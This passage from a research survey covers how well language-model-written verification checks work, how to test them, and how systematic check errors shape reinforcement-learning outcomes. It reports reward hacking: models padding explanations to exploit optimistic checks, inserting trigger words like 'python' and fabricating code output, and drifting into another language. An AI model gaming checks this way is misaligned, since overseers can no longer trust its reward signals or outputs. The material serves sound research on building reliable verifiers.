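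Testing each check on a single correct attempt would expose every useless one, if the author had such an attempt. In the main comparison, GPT-6-astra's checks failed to accept the plain reference solution on 68 of the 222 tasks. Unforeseen approaches add to the problem, since the checks accepted 69% of reference solutions but only 57% of solutions that took a different route. But these approaches can't be the main problem, because so many checks fail the reference solution too.

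Resistance to attacks is a poor measure of quality for the same reason. On state tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's checks accepted none of the attacks but only 23.0% of the valid attempts.

### A permitted query that failed nine valid attempts

In one task, a bank's customer-service agent has to submit a card application that the customer requested and record a closure reason. GPT-6-astra, running in Claude Code, wrote the check.

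The check was supposed to catch unrelated changes to the customer's records. GPT-6-astra wrote a list of allowed tools, and the check rejected any attempt that used a tool not on it. The list left out a query that displays the customer's past disputes, even though the query only reads information, the task permits it, and the public list of tools includes it.

All nine valid attempts in the hidden set used the query, and the check rejected all nine. It reported an "unrelated or unsupported mutation", meaning a forbidden change, although a read-only query can't change anything. The check stopped there and never replayed the attempts to test whether they had submitted the application and recorded the reason.

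GPT-6-astra had written an example of a correct attempt to test the check, but it had already used up its allowance of program runs, so the check couldn't replay the example and returned a fail. The model delivered the check anyway, with a note that testing on correct attempts was incomplete. More runs would not have revealed the omission, because the example didn't use the dispute query either and could have passed without it.

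The list of tools was a proxy for the real requirement that nothing unrelated should change. Comparing the database before and after the attempt would have tested that directly, and a forgotten query would not have affected the result.

### Self-tests that miss the mistake

Yin and colleagues examined 16 failed checks that GPT-6-astra, in various configurations, had written for 12 tasks. They traced the failures to conditions that the task did not justify. Because they selected only checks that had failed, the cases show how such errors survive testing but not how common each kind is. The 16 checks divide evenly into two groups.

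In eight cases the agent's tests passed, but they used only solutions that the unjustified condition already allowed. The researchers call this confirmatory self-testing. One task concerned a fault in Django, a Python framework for websites. To protect the test files, the check rejected any repair that edited a file named `__init__.py`. Ordinary Django source files also have that name, and all four valid repairs in the hidden set edited one. The agent's own sample repair edited a different file, `query.py`. The agent fixed technical problems until the sample repair passed and a wrong one failed, but none of its tests triggered the bad condition.

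More sample repairs in `query.py` or more wrong repairs would not have helped. A wrong repair should fail, so its failure doesn't show whether the check rejected it for a good reason. The useful test is to pick a condition in the check, look for where the task requires it, and try a valid attempt that violates it. Dropping the condition does not necessarily make a check lenient. Another of GPT-6-astra's checks for the same fault allowed edits to any source file, and it accepted all four valid repairs and rejected all ten wrong ones.

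In the other eight cases, including the bank's, the agent never saw its check accept a complete correct attempt. Another example is a shop order with three office items: a keyboard, a chair and headphones. The check recognised office items from a list of words that included "headset" but not "headphones", so it counted two items instead of the required three and rejected all nine valid attempts.

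The limit of 20 program runs per task helps to explain why agents skipped this step, because exploring the environment and testing the check both used up runs. At a higher reasoning effort, GPT-6-astra exceeded the limit on 77 of 127 tasks in one harness, up from 4, and on 98 in the other, up from 21. In the first harness, it ran out of runs on 30 of 32 customer-service tasks before it had written a first version of the check. The extra effort changed the overall score by only +0.5 points in the first harness and −1.3 in the second. Yin and colleagues suggest reserving some runs for testing the finished check, but they haven't measured whether that helps.

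A task about exchanging earphones shows how performing a task can help a model write its check. In one harness, Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned about what a correct exchange should look like but never carried it out successfully, and its check rejected all nine valid attempts. In Claude Code, the same model performed the exchange and saved the resulting database. Its check compared attempts with that database and accepted all nine valid ones. Both checks rejected all eight wrong attempts. The harnesses differed in other ways, but only the successful check used an expected result that came from the environment instead of the model's reasoning.

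### Better instructions for the author

*Veritas* tries to prevent such errors without changing the model. It starts from OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, and adds three things to what the model receives.

The first is an evidence header, which lists what the check will be able to see. It is meant to prevent checks from looking for evidence that isn't available or overlooking evidence that is. If the evidence can't show whether a requirement was met, the header forbids inventing a criterion for it. The header also ranks the database above the conversation on any question the database can settle, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. In one banking task, the researchers took an otherwise correct attempt and removed the step that records an identity check. The check from plain OpenCode still passed the attempt, because the customer had mentioned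 a date of birth in the conversation. The check from Veritas looked for the record and rejected the attempt.

The second addition is a library of 19,603 rules about finance, law, airlines and banking, for requirements that the instruction leaves out. The model searches it like a folder of files and uses only the rules that apply. In one airline task, a customer with silver membership wants a basic-economy ticket and all the free baggage she is entitled to. Claude Code without the additions looked at existing basic-economy bookings, saw that none included a bag, and required zero bags. With the additions, it found a rule that gave silver members two bags in ordinary economy, guessed that basic economy would allow one fewer, and correctly required one.

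That rule came from another task in the same benchmark. The library's airline section consists entirely of such rules, and its banking section of the titles of the benchmark's policy documents. Someone who needs checks for a new company would first have to collect comparable rules, so they would probably get a smaller benefit than the one measured here.

The third addition is a set of nine principles for the model to follow, which address checks that are too strict, too lenient or never finished. One is to use the weakest comparison that still separates correct attempts from wrong ones. Another is to confirm, before stopping, that the file exists and loads.

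A check that uses the weakest comparison can pass wrong answers. In one task, an agent studies 11 protein sequences with marked positions and has to predict the corresponding positions in six new ones. The correct positions all hold cysteine, an amino acid. When Qwen3.7-Plus wrote the check in its vendor's harness, it guessed a rule for the answer and required an exact match, so the check rejected the correct solution. In Veritas, the same model wrote a check that tested only the format and whether each position held cysteine. This check gave the right verdict on all seven test attempts, but the six wrong ones had either no answer file or a damaged one, so the perfect score doesn't show that the check would also pass an attempt that listed every cysteine. A model in training could easily discover this.

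### How much the instructions help

*Veritas* measures agreement with the official checks by Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of attempts on which the two verdicts agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose the official check passes one attempt in three. A generated check that fails everything agrees with it two thirds of the time, which is exactly what chance predicts, so its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1. A missing verdict counts as a wrong one.

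With the same model, GLM-5.2, in every harness, the results on the four benchmarks with executable official checks were:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Plain OpenCode | Best of seven plain harnesses | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 0.563 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 0.678 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 0.336 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
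| TB-Science | Scientific computing | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

The lead over the best plain harness is between 0.03 and 0.08. Two runs of plain Claude Code on τ²-bench differed by 0.083, so any one of these leads could be luck, though luck is less likely to explain all four. The last two rows are better evidence because the researchers finished designing the additions before they started using those benchmarks.

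The additions depend on one another. On τ²-bench, removing the authoring principles cut kappa to 0.250, far below plain OpenCode. Without the principles, the model used the extra information to write more conditions, which rejected more of the correct attempts. Removing the library lowered kappa to 0.472, and removing the header lowered it to 0.726, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

The results also depend on the model. Veritas beat the vendor's harness on all four benchmarks with Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash. With GPT-5.6-sol, it lost to Codex on three benchmarks. There was too little to compare on the fourth, τ²-bench, because GPT-5.6-sol delivered a check for none of the 47 banking tasks in Veritas and for only two in Codex.

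### Strict generated checks and lenient official ones

On Terminal-Bench, the Veritas checks accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Missing verdicts explain little of this, since only 7 of the 189 attempts had none. On 97% of the tasks, the same checks rejected an agent that did nothing.

The official checks more often made the opposite mistake of accepting faulty solutions. The researchers cut short or damaged the reference solutions in 133 ways, and the official tests accepted 44 of the results. On inspection by hand, 34 of the 44 still met every stated requirement, for instance because the cut had removed only a line that printed a message. The other 10 broke a requirement that the tests did not cover.

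The comparison is somewhat biased towards this conclusion. On 22 of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, the reference solution failed its own official tests. The researchers attributed these failures to their computing environment and excluded the tasks. That may well be right, but it also kept out of the results any official check strict enough to reject its own reference solution. An audit of another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, found errors in both directions. A language model searched the official checks for faults, and a second model tried to refute each finding. Of the 158 faults that survived, 91 made the check too lenient and 29 made it too strict. The audit did not confirm most of these by running an example.

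Both studies score generated checks by their agreement with the official verdict, so lenient official checks make the scores harder to interpret. A generated check loses marks if it correctly rejects an attempt that the official check wrongly accepts. Both teams screened the official checks first, but some of the remaining verdicts may still be wrong.

Research on programming problems shows that either check can be wrong in such a disagreement. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a problem on which model-written tests lowered the pass rate of supposedly correct solutions by 7.33 percentage points. Someone inspected the case and found that the tests had caught real bugs. On other problems, the tests used inputs that the problem statement rules out, so they rejected correct programs. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*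 (2026) also reports that invalid model-written tests often cause false rejections. Nobody can tell which check is wrong without looking at the case.

Three researchers worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent. Neither study involved training a model on the generated checks. Yin and colleagues included deliberate attacks, but they prepared all the attempts beforehand, and most of the attempts in *Veritas* are altered copies of a reference solution or runs that did nothing. The scores therefore measure how well a check matches the official one on a fixed set of attempts. Tracking an oracle is harder, because the check's verdicts must also stay right on attempts by a model that has learned what the check rewards.

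### Learning a check from labelled attempts

*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) takes the missing examples from an existing collection of outputs labeled correct or incorrect, then searches for a small set of Python functions that reproduces the labels.

A language model first writes several candidate sets. The program then picks a promising set and shows the model some outputs that it wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected. The model diagnoses the errors and writes up to three revised sets, and the cycle repeats 20 times. To choose which set $V$ to revise next, the program calculates

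$$\text{F1} + \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\log(1+T)}{1+t}} - \beta\,|V| + \gamma f$$

F1 measures agreement with the labels and falls when a set accepts incorrect outputs or rejects correct ones. The second term is larger for sets that the search has rarely tried, where $t$ is the number of visits to this set and $T$ is the number of visits to all sets. The third term lowers the score as the number of functions, $|V|$, increases. The last term, $f$, is 1 if the set classifies more than half of the correct outputs and more than half of the incorrect ones correctly, and 0 otherwise, so it is 0 for a check that rejects everything. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are tuned for each benchmark.

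The final sets contained one to six functions. On a benchmark of complicated function calls, the search raised the F1 of GPT-5.4's checks from 30.1 to 85.1 out of 100, and that of Gemini-3.1 Pro's from 55.6 to 96.4. These figures overstate how well the method works, because they come from the same labelled outputs that guided the search. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tried the checks, unchanged, on another model's answers to the same problems. GPT-5.4's final set scored 49.7 on those answers, no better than its first draft, while Gemini-3.1 Pro's scored 74.3, up from 23.7 for its draft. Some of the checks had mainly captured one model's habits rather than the task.

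The most common kind of function, both before and after the search, examines the format or structure of an output. In mathematics, the instructions forbid storing the known answers, so a check may have to predict correctness partly from these features. That can work as long as well-formed outputs tend to be correct, but a model rewarded for these features can learn to produce them without getting the answer right.

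The labels in these experiments came from the benchmarks' own checks, so the learned functions replaced checks that already existed. The method would be more useful where people, or an oracle too slow for training, can judge a few hundred outputs but not the many thousands that a training run produces. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka propose using the learned checks as a reward in reinforcement learning, but so far have only given them to a model as tools for reviewing its drafts. The tools raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on an instruction-following test from 34.7% to 51.7%.

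## How much error in a check training can bear

The best model in Yin and colleagues' main comparison wrote checks that passed 67.4% of correct attempts and, if missing verdicts count as errors, 5.4% of wrong ones. A model can learn the right behaviour from such checks if their errors are random, but it can learn the wrong behaviour from much more accurate checks if the errors follow a pattern it can reproduce.

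### Random errors weaken the signal

Let $T$ be the true positive rate and $F$ the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong attempts that the check passes. A pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, so a correct attempt earns $T$ on average and a wrong one earns $F$. The training program then subtracts the group's average reward. If a share $q$ of the attempts is correct, that average is about $qT + (1-q)F$, and the subtraction leaves

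$$\text{correct: } (1-q)(T-F) \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } -q(T-F)$$

With a perfect check, the average advantages would be $1-q$ and $-q$. Errors therefore multiply each average advantage by $T-F$, which shrinks it but doesn't change its sign as long as $T$ exceeds $F$. With $T = 0.674$ and $F = 0.054$, the factor is 0.62.

Statisticians call $T-F$ Youden's index, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) builds a theory of noisy rewards on it. If the index is positive, the model learns, and the noise mainly affects how fast. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, training makes the model worse.

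The derivation assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the attempt is correct. A correct attempt must be equally likely to pass whatever its method, its format or the task, and the errors must fall afresh each time so that they average out. The derivation also leaves out the division by the group's standard deviation. This adds a further factor, as Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, point out. In a large group, the factor makes noise much more costly on hard tasks:

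| Correct attempts | Lead of correct over wrong attempts, perfect check | Same lead, $T = 0.674$, $F = 0.054$ | Share of rewarded attempts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 1.6 | 76% |
| 1% | 10.1 | 2.6 | 11% |

The middle columns give the average difference in advantage. The last column is $qT / (qT + (1-q)F)$. If 10 of 1,000 attempts are correct, about 7 of them pass, along with 53 of the 990 wrong ones.

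A model can still learn when only 11% of its rewards are deserved. If errors are random, attempts like those 53 undeserved passes will fail 19 times out of 20, and the penalties will outweigh the occasional reward. But if the 53 have something in common, such as a phrase or a shortcut, training makes the model produce it more often. So on hard tasks, whether training works depends almost entirely on whether errors are random.

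### What the average rates hide

The average $T$ and $F$ of a set of checks may not match any check in the set. In the run where 75 of GPT-6-astra's 222 checks rejected everything, $T-F$ averages 0.59, but it is 0 for those 75 and about 0.89 for the other 147. A model training on these tasks would get about 89% of the signal on two thirds of them and none on the rest.

Setting aside the useless checks, which never give a reward, raises $T$ and $F$ by the same factor of about 1.5. So if the tasks are equally hard, the share of rewarded attempts that are correct stays the same.

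Useless checks mainly leave a gap in what the model learns. The gap is small if these checks are spread evenly over the tasks, but serious if they cluster in one kind of task, because the model then gets no practice at it. One check in that run passed only wrong work, so its $T-F$ is negative and training on its task would favour the wrong attempt, even though the average over all tasks looks good.

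### Experiments with random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, deliberately corrupted a good check. They trained Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 374 short Python exercises with three tests each, and measured its progress on 90 others with uncorrupted tests. In the main experiment, the program picked each group of attempts with probability $p$ and inverted all of that group's test results. Inverting all the rewards in a group exactly reverses the advantages, so on average the model gets $1-2p$ times the correct signal. This factor is again $T-F$, with $T = 1-p$ and $F = p$.

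The score without noise was 0.890. It fell by less than 1 point at noise rates up to 20% and by 2 points at 30%, where in theory only 40% of the signal remains. At 40% noise it dropped substantially. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, since at 20% noise the true effect could range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

This tolerance applies only to noise that affects whole groups. When the program corrupted results for individual attempts at a rate of 10%, the best score fell by 3 to 5 points, compared with at most 1.4 points for group noise at the same rate. (Most of these comparisons use only one or two runs.) Dividing by the group's standard deviation probably explains part of the difference. If all eight attempts in a group are wrong, inverting all eight rewards leaves them equal and gives no attempt an advantage, but inverting only one gives that wrong attempt an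 advantage of about 2.6.

Some of the improvement may also have little to do with programming. The model lost 0.25 points whenever it failed to produce a block of code, and the noise did not affect this penalty. Early answers often ran out of space, so the model could gain a good deal just by learning to finish.

Tolerance for error also varies between models. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were inverted, even though $T-F$ is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

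Positive results with Qwen models need particular caution. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. Random rewards have a $T-F$ of zero, so the model should learn nothing from them. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The training method may amplify habits the model already had, or the model may have seen the test questions before. Either way, improvement under a noisy check does not prove that the model learned from the check.

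In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. They varied the check's false rejection and false acceptance rates separately, between 0 and 50%, and gave the models 8, 16 or 32 attempts per problem. They conclude that more attempts cannot make up for a noisy check and that false rejections do more damage than false acceptances.

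Their own formulas, fitted to the final accuracy of each model, don't support the second conclusion. The changes that these formulas predict, in percentage points, are:

| Error added to a perfect check | 0.5B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% false rejections | −2.1 | +7.8 |
| 30% false acceptances | −6.1 | +8.5 |

False acceptances harm the smaller model more than false rejections do, but the two errors harm the larger model almost equally. It is also hard to believe that making a check wrong 30% of the time improves a model by 8 points. Each setting was run only once, so the formula may be fitting chance differences or fitting a curve to data that don't follow one.

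The first conclusion needs a qualification, because extra attempts made up for the check's errors in one case. When both error rates were 30%, the larger model did better with 64 attempts per problem than with 4 attempts and a perfect check. But making sixteen times as many attempts takes much more computation than using a better check, and a perfect check with 64 attempts would probably still do better.

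### Errors that follow a pattern

A real check usually makes the same mistake on every attempt of the same kind. The sorting check at the start would always pass the function that deletes repeated words. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes this problem in real test suites, whose false acceptances are tied to particular tasks and persist, so they don't average out as random errors do.

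Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a computer can calculate. They took an exact check, gave it one fault at a time, and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on its verdicts. When the check had no faults, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

Systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning. One faulty check rejected every correct answer that used a common mathematical notation, and the models dropped the notation and then learned to add. Another rejected correct answers in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen and OLMo both eventually learned arithmetic under this check, but they also picked up unwanted habits. Qwen answered in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

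Systematic false acceptances did more harm. When the check also accepted answers close to the right one, almost all the models' answers were close enough to earn a reward by about step 50. This left the models little to learn from, and their accuracy levelled off too low.

The researchers then tried a check that accepts close answers on only one side of the true answer. With a tolerance of 10% and a true answer of 100, for example, it might accept 100 to 110 instead of 90 to 110. This check wrongly accepts fewer answers at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, apparently because it steadily pushes the model towards answers that are too high or too low.

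Two other checks accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly". When it was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a clean check. A model can start an answer with "Certainly" and still do the sum as before. But to include "python", the model wrote Python code and made up the output, because it couldn't run the code.

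Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$,

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of attempts that contain the trigger and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that attempt $y$ would have under an exact check. $C(t)$ is positive if attempts with the trigger are better than average. They repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases and found that the result depended on $C(t)$ and on how common the phrase was before training:

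| | Attempts with the phrase are better than average | Attempts with the phrase are worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase common at the start | Accuracy levels off too low | Accuracy collapses |
| Phrase rare at the start | The phrase can spread, and accuracy levels off | The phrase usually dies out |

This problem doesn't show up in the index $T-F$ before training. A check that is perfect except that it accepts wrong answers containing a fairly rare phrase starts with a $T-F$ close to 1. As the phrase spreads during training, $F$ rises towards 1 and $T-F$ falls towards zero.

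When an exact check replaced the faulty one at every tenth step, runs that would have levelled off were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using the exact check at every second step. Even then, most models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### An experiment with an exact oracle for explanations

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) ask whether a developer can predict the damage before training. In their task, a model has to explain the decisions of an authorization policy, a list of rules that allows or blocks an AI agent's actions. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the target and the user's role, which combine in 124,416 possible ways. The first rule that matches a request decides whether it is allowed, and the model has to cite the features responsible for that decision.

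Because the number of combinations is finite, a program can work out the true reasons for a decision exactly. A set of features is *sufficient* if the decision stays the same however the other features change. It is a *minimal sufficient reason* if, in addition, no feature can be dropped without making the set insufficient. For example, if a policy blocks exactly those requests that contain a secret and go to an outside address, these two features are the minimal sufficient reason for blocking a request.

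The exact score combines precision $P$, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, with recall $R$, the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers:

$$\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

It also subtracts penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. An explanation that cites only the secret and the outside address scores 1. One that cites all ten features has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, so it scores 0.33.

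The researchers then spoiled this check in seven ways, each resembling a shortcut that a developer might take:

- The *outcome-only* check looks only at whether the explanation states the right decision.
- The *sufficiency* check tests how far the cited features guarantee the decision.
- The *recall-only* check ignores precision.
- The *noisy* check misreads each feature as cited or not cited with a fixed probability.
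- The *coarse* check cannot tell similar features apart.
- The *outdated* check uses a policy with one rule missing.
- The *judge* check uses a language model to read which features the explanation cites.

Before training, they compared each check's scores with the exact scores on prepared explanations for 60 requests. Some of these explanations were accurate, while others were incomplete, padded or wrong. They recorded each check's *selection error*, which is the probability that the check gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations of different true quality, with ties counting as one half. They also recorded whether the check was *optimistic*, scoring too high on average, or *pessimistic*, scoring too low.

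For a pass-or-fail check that compares a correct attempt with a wrong one, selection error is just another form of Youden's index:

$$\text{selection error} = \frac{1-(T-F)}{2}$$

It is 0.19 when $T = 0.674$ and $F = 0.054$. The new measure is useful because it also works for graded scores and its sign gives information that $T-F$ does not.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps on each check. The exact oracle scored every attempt, but its scores did not affect the reward. The model's average true score was 0.731 before training. The table shows its average after training on 96 cases from policies that it had not trained on, with two values where the researchers ran the experiment twice.

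| Check used for training | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Coarse | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated | 0.023 or 0.042, depending on the missing rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Judge | 0.090 (on the training policies) | 0.865 |
| Noisy, 5% | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Outcome-only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
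| Recall-only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |

The researchers distinguish four outcomes. The first is reward hacking, which happened with the sufficiency and recall-only checks. Both are optimistic, and neither penalises extra features, so the model learned to pad its explanations with them. In one run with the sufficiency check, the check's score was 0.940 at the end, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. The explanations did not get longer, so a limit on length would not have caught the padding.

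With the outcome-only check, nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all the attempts in a group earned the same reward and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. This check had the highest selection error but did less damage than the sufficiency check because it rarely changed the model.

At 15% and 30% noise, the model ended below its starting point, about as low as it did with the sufficiency check. The researchers say that noise diluted the signal, but that description is too mild for this result. A 15% chance of misreading each feature corrupts about 80% of explanations, because each explanation has ten features. In an earlier version without a limit on the size of updates, the same noise lowered the score to 0.083.

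The coarse, outdated and judge checks did little or no harm. The outdated check badly underestimated quality, giving 0.619 to a model whose true score was 0.875. But it usually ranked explanations correctly, and training compares attempts within a group, so scoring them all too low makes little difference.

The sign of the gap depends on which attempts are measured. The judge was slightly pessimistic on the prepared explanations, but at the start of training it gave the model's own explanations 0.884 when their true score was 0.731. The sign can also change for a pass-or-fail check. With $T = 0.674$ and $F = 0.054$, the check is pessimistic if 20% of attempts are correct, because false rejections outnumber false acceptances. If 1% are correct, it is optimistic, because false acceptances outnumber false rejections by about sixteen to one.

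### What held up when the researchers repeated it

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula to their results:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta \, s \, u$$

Damage is how far the final true score falls below the score reached with exact rewards, $s$ is the selection error, and $u$ is the share of training steps that carry signal. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic checks and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so the same selection error did 2.3 times as much damage when the check was optimistic. The formula was derived after the first set of runs had finished, so its good fit to those runs is weak evidence that it can predict damage in others.

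They therefore repeated the experiment in different software, with Qwen3-4B and with Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from another developer. The sufficiency check did damage in all ten new runs, and the damage exceeded twice its standard error in seven. The padding also reappeared each time. Optimistic checks again did more damage for the same selection error, by a factor of 3.2, although the plausible range is 1.0 to 10.5.

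The damage was smaller in the new runs, at between 0.017 and 0.096, than in the original runs, where it was 0.218. The researchers tested several explanations, including numerical precision and the number of parameters that training could change, but none accounted for the difference. Giving Phi more preparation before reinforcement learning did raise its damage from 0.017 to 0.087, which suggests that a model needs some skill before it can exploit a check.

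They also tried 14 real public policies. The model that had learned to pad still cited nearly every feature. It got the highest overall score of any version because citing many features happened to raise the score on these policies, so the fault did not show in the overall score. Training on the real policies was uninformative because the task was too easy. Even with exact rewards, 85 of 150 steps provided no signal.

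No model in these experiments had more than about 4 billion parameters. A larger model might find subtler faults than padding, or it might explain the decisions so well that padding would gain it little. The experiments give good evidence that a check's ranking errors and generosity are worth measuring before training, but their constants can't be used to set a tolerable error rate elsewhere.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

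The title of Plesner and colleagues' paper says that an imperfect verifier is good enough, while Egashira and colleagues describe collapse after a small initial error. Both can be right, because Plesner's team redrew its errors at random for each group, while Egashira's team used an error that the model could learn to trigger. Plesner's team saw this contrast in their own work when they replaced the tests with judge models. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score then declined while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, but the pattern is what one would expect if the model had found something that the weaker judge scored too highly.

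But a persistent error is not always exploitable. Gupta and Joshi report that gaps in real test suites inflated a model's training reward by 8.37 points but changed its accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The false acceptances did not become more common over 800 steps, perhaps because they were too specific to individual tasks for the model to find a general trick. This is reassuring for ordinary gaps in tests, though a stronger model might find a trick that this one missed.

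Researchers also disagree about which kind of error is worse. Mitsuhashi and colleagues say false rejections are worse, but the experiments in *Rate or Fate?* suggest that false acceptances are. Gupta and Joshi report that at a $T-F$ of 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for a clean check. *OS-Themis* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, argues that false acceptances matter more once the check passes enough of the good attempts to keep learning stable.

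Much of this depends on how hard the tasks are. Take the check with $T = 0.674$ and $F = 0.054$ again, and compare two repairs by the average lead that they give to correct attempts:

| Correct attempts | Check as it is | No false rejections | Half as many false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

When 20% of attempts are correct, removing the false rejections is clearly better than reducing the false acceptances. When 1% are correct, the two repairs help almost equally, even though the first lowers the false rejection rate by 33 percentage points and the second lowers the false acceptance rate by less than 3.

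This comparison still assumes random errors. If the errors are systematic, false acceptances are more dangerous because the model can learn to produce the wrong answers that the check accepts. A false rejection only withholds a reward, which the model can often earn another way, as Qwen did in Chinese. But if a check rejects every attempt at some kind of task, the model can't earn a reward for that kind of task at all.

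Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a check is wrong than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. The error rate still matters to some extent. In one experiment they cover, judges that were 81% accurate or less made a model worse, while judges that were 92% accurate or more improved it. The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, most used mathematics, and none trained agents on tasks like those in Yin and colleagues' benchmark.

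This means the 75 GPT-6-astra checks that reject everything are less of a concern than you might expect from their number. The other 147 are the greater risk because they pass about 8% of wrong attempts. Training can easily tolerate this if the attempts that pass have nothing in common, but if they share a shortcut, a model will have plenty of chances to find it.

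## Testing a check before training

Before anyone trains on a check, they can run it on attempts whose correctness they already know. Yin and colleagues and *Veritas* both tested the official checks of existing benchmarks in this way before using them to score generated ones. Their procedures overlap, and together they give these steps:

| Step | Catches | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution passes | Checks that reject everything | Checks that accept only the reference solution |
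| The untouched starting state fails | Checks that accept everything | Checks that accept half-finished work |
| Repeated runs agree | Verdicts that depend on timing or random data | Checks that are wrong every time |
| Permitted variations pass | Conditions that the task does not contain | Unjustified conditions that no variation violates |
| Near misses and deliberate attacks fail | Missing conditions | Shortcuts that nobody thought of |
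| Breaking part of the check changes a verdict | Parts of the check that no test case exercises | Conditions the check never had |
| People settle disagreements by the task's wording | Wrong labels and wrong verdicts | Errors that label and verdict share |

The sorting check with three stored answers passes the tests in the top three rows. It accepts the correct function, rejects the one that returns the list unchanged, and gives the same verdict on every run. Its errors appear only when someone tries a permitted variation, such as alphabetical order for words of equal length, which it wrongly rejects, or a near miss, such as deleting repeated words, which it wrongly accepts.

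A newly invented task may have no reference solution. The pipeline in *Veritas* therefore tests only whether a new check crashes or accepts an attempt known to be wrong, such as the starting state. If the check does either, the model gets one chance to rewrite it. This test can't catch a check that rejects every attempt.

### Missing results that count as passes

Yin and colleagues call their audit Verifier4Verifier. It removed 45 of their original 267 tasks because the official checks had confirmed faults:

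| Tasks | Fault |
|---|---|
| 35 | The program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes |
| 5 | The answer key contradicted the task's rules on which arguments an agent may leave out |
| 3 | The program misread a symbol in the test output and gave full credit for an empty report |
| 1 | The check looked for a pop-up in a web browser, and passed the attempt if the browser failed to start |
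| 1 | The same attempt got different verdicts on different runs |

The 35 tasks with the skipped tests and the two at the bottom all came from Terminal-Bench, which lost all 37 of its tasks. One faulty program caused 35 of the 45 exclusions, so there are far fewer than 45 separate faults, and one repair might fix most of the excluded tasks.

In 39 of the 45 tasks, the check could treat a missing result as a good one. To prevent this, the checks in *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, give no reward if the program doesn't build, if fewer test cases run than the check declares, or if grading runs out of time.

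Running a check on the untouched starting state shows whether it rewards an agent for doing nothing, and many official checks do. *Veritas* ran this test on 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. In 24 of the airline tasks, the correct solution changes nothing in the database, so an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state. The checks for 23 of these tasks covered only the database and gave full marks for doing nothing.

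Running a check more than once matters most when the check is itself a model. The researchers had the judge model from another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, grade the same answers twice with its randomness set to zero, and its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. Verdicts changed on only 2 of 140 software tasks whose checks run ordinary tests.

The software checks were run three times. Running a check three times on a single attempt is a weak test, because a check that errs at random one time in ten will still give the same result all three times 73% of the time. With seven attempts, the chance that it gives consistent results on every attempt falls to 11%, so it helps to repeat the whole set.

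### Failing before the fix and passing after it

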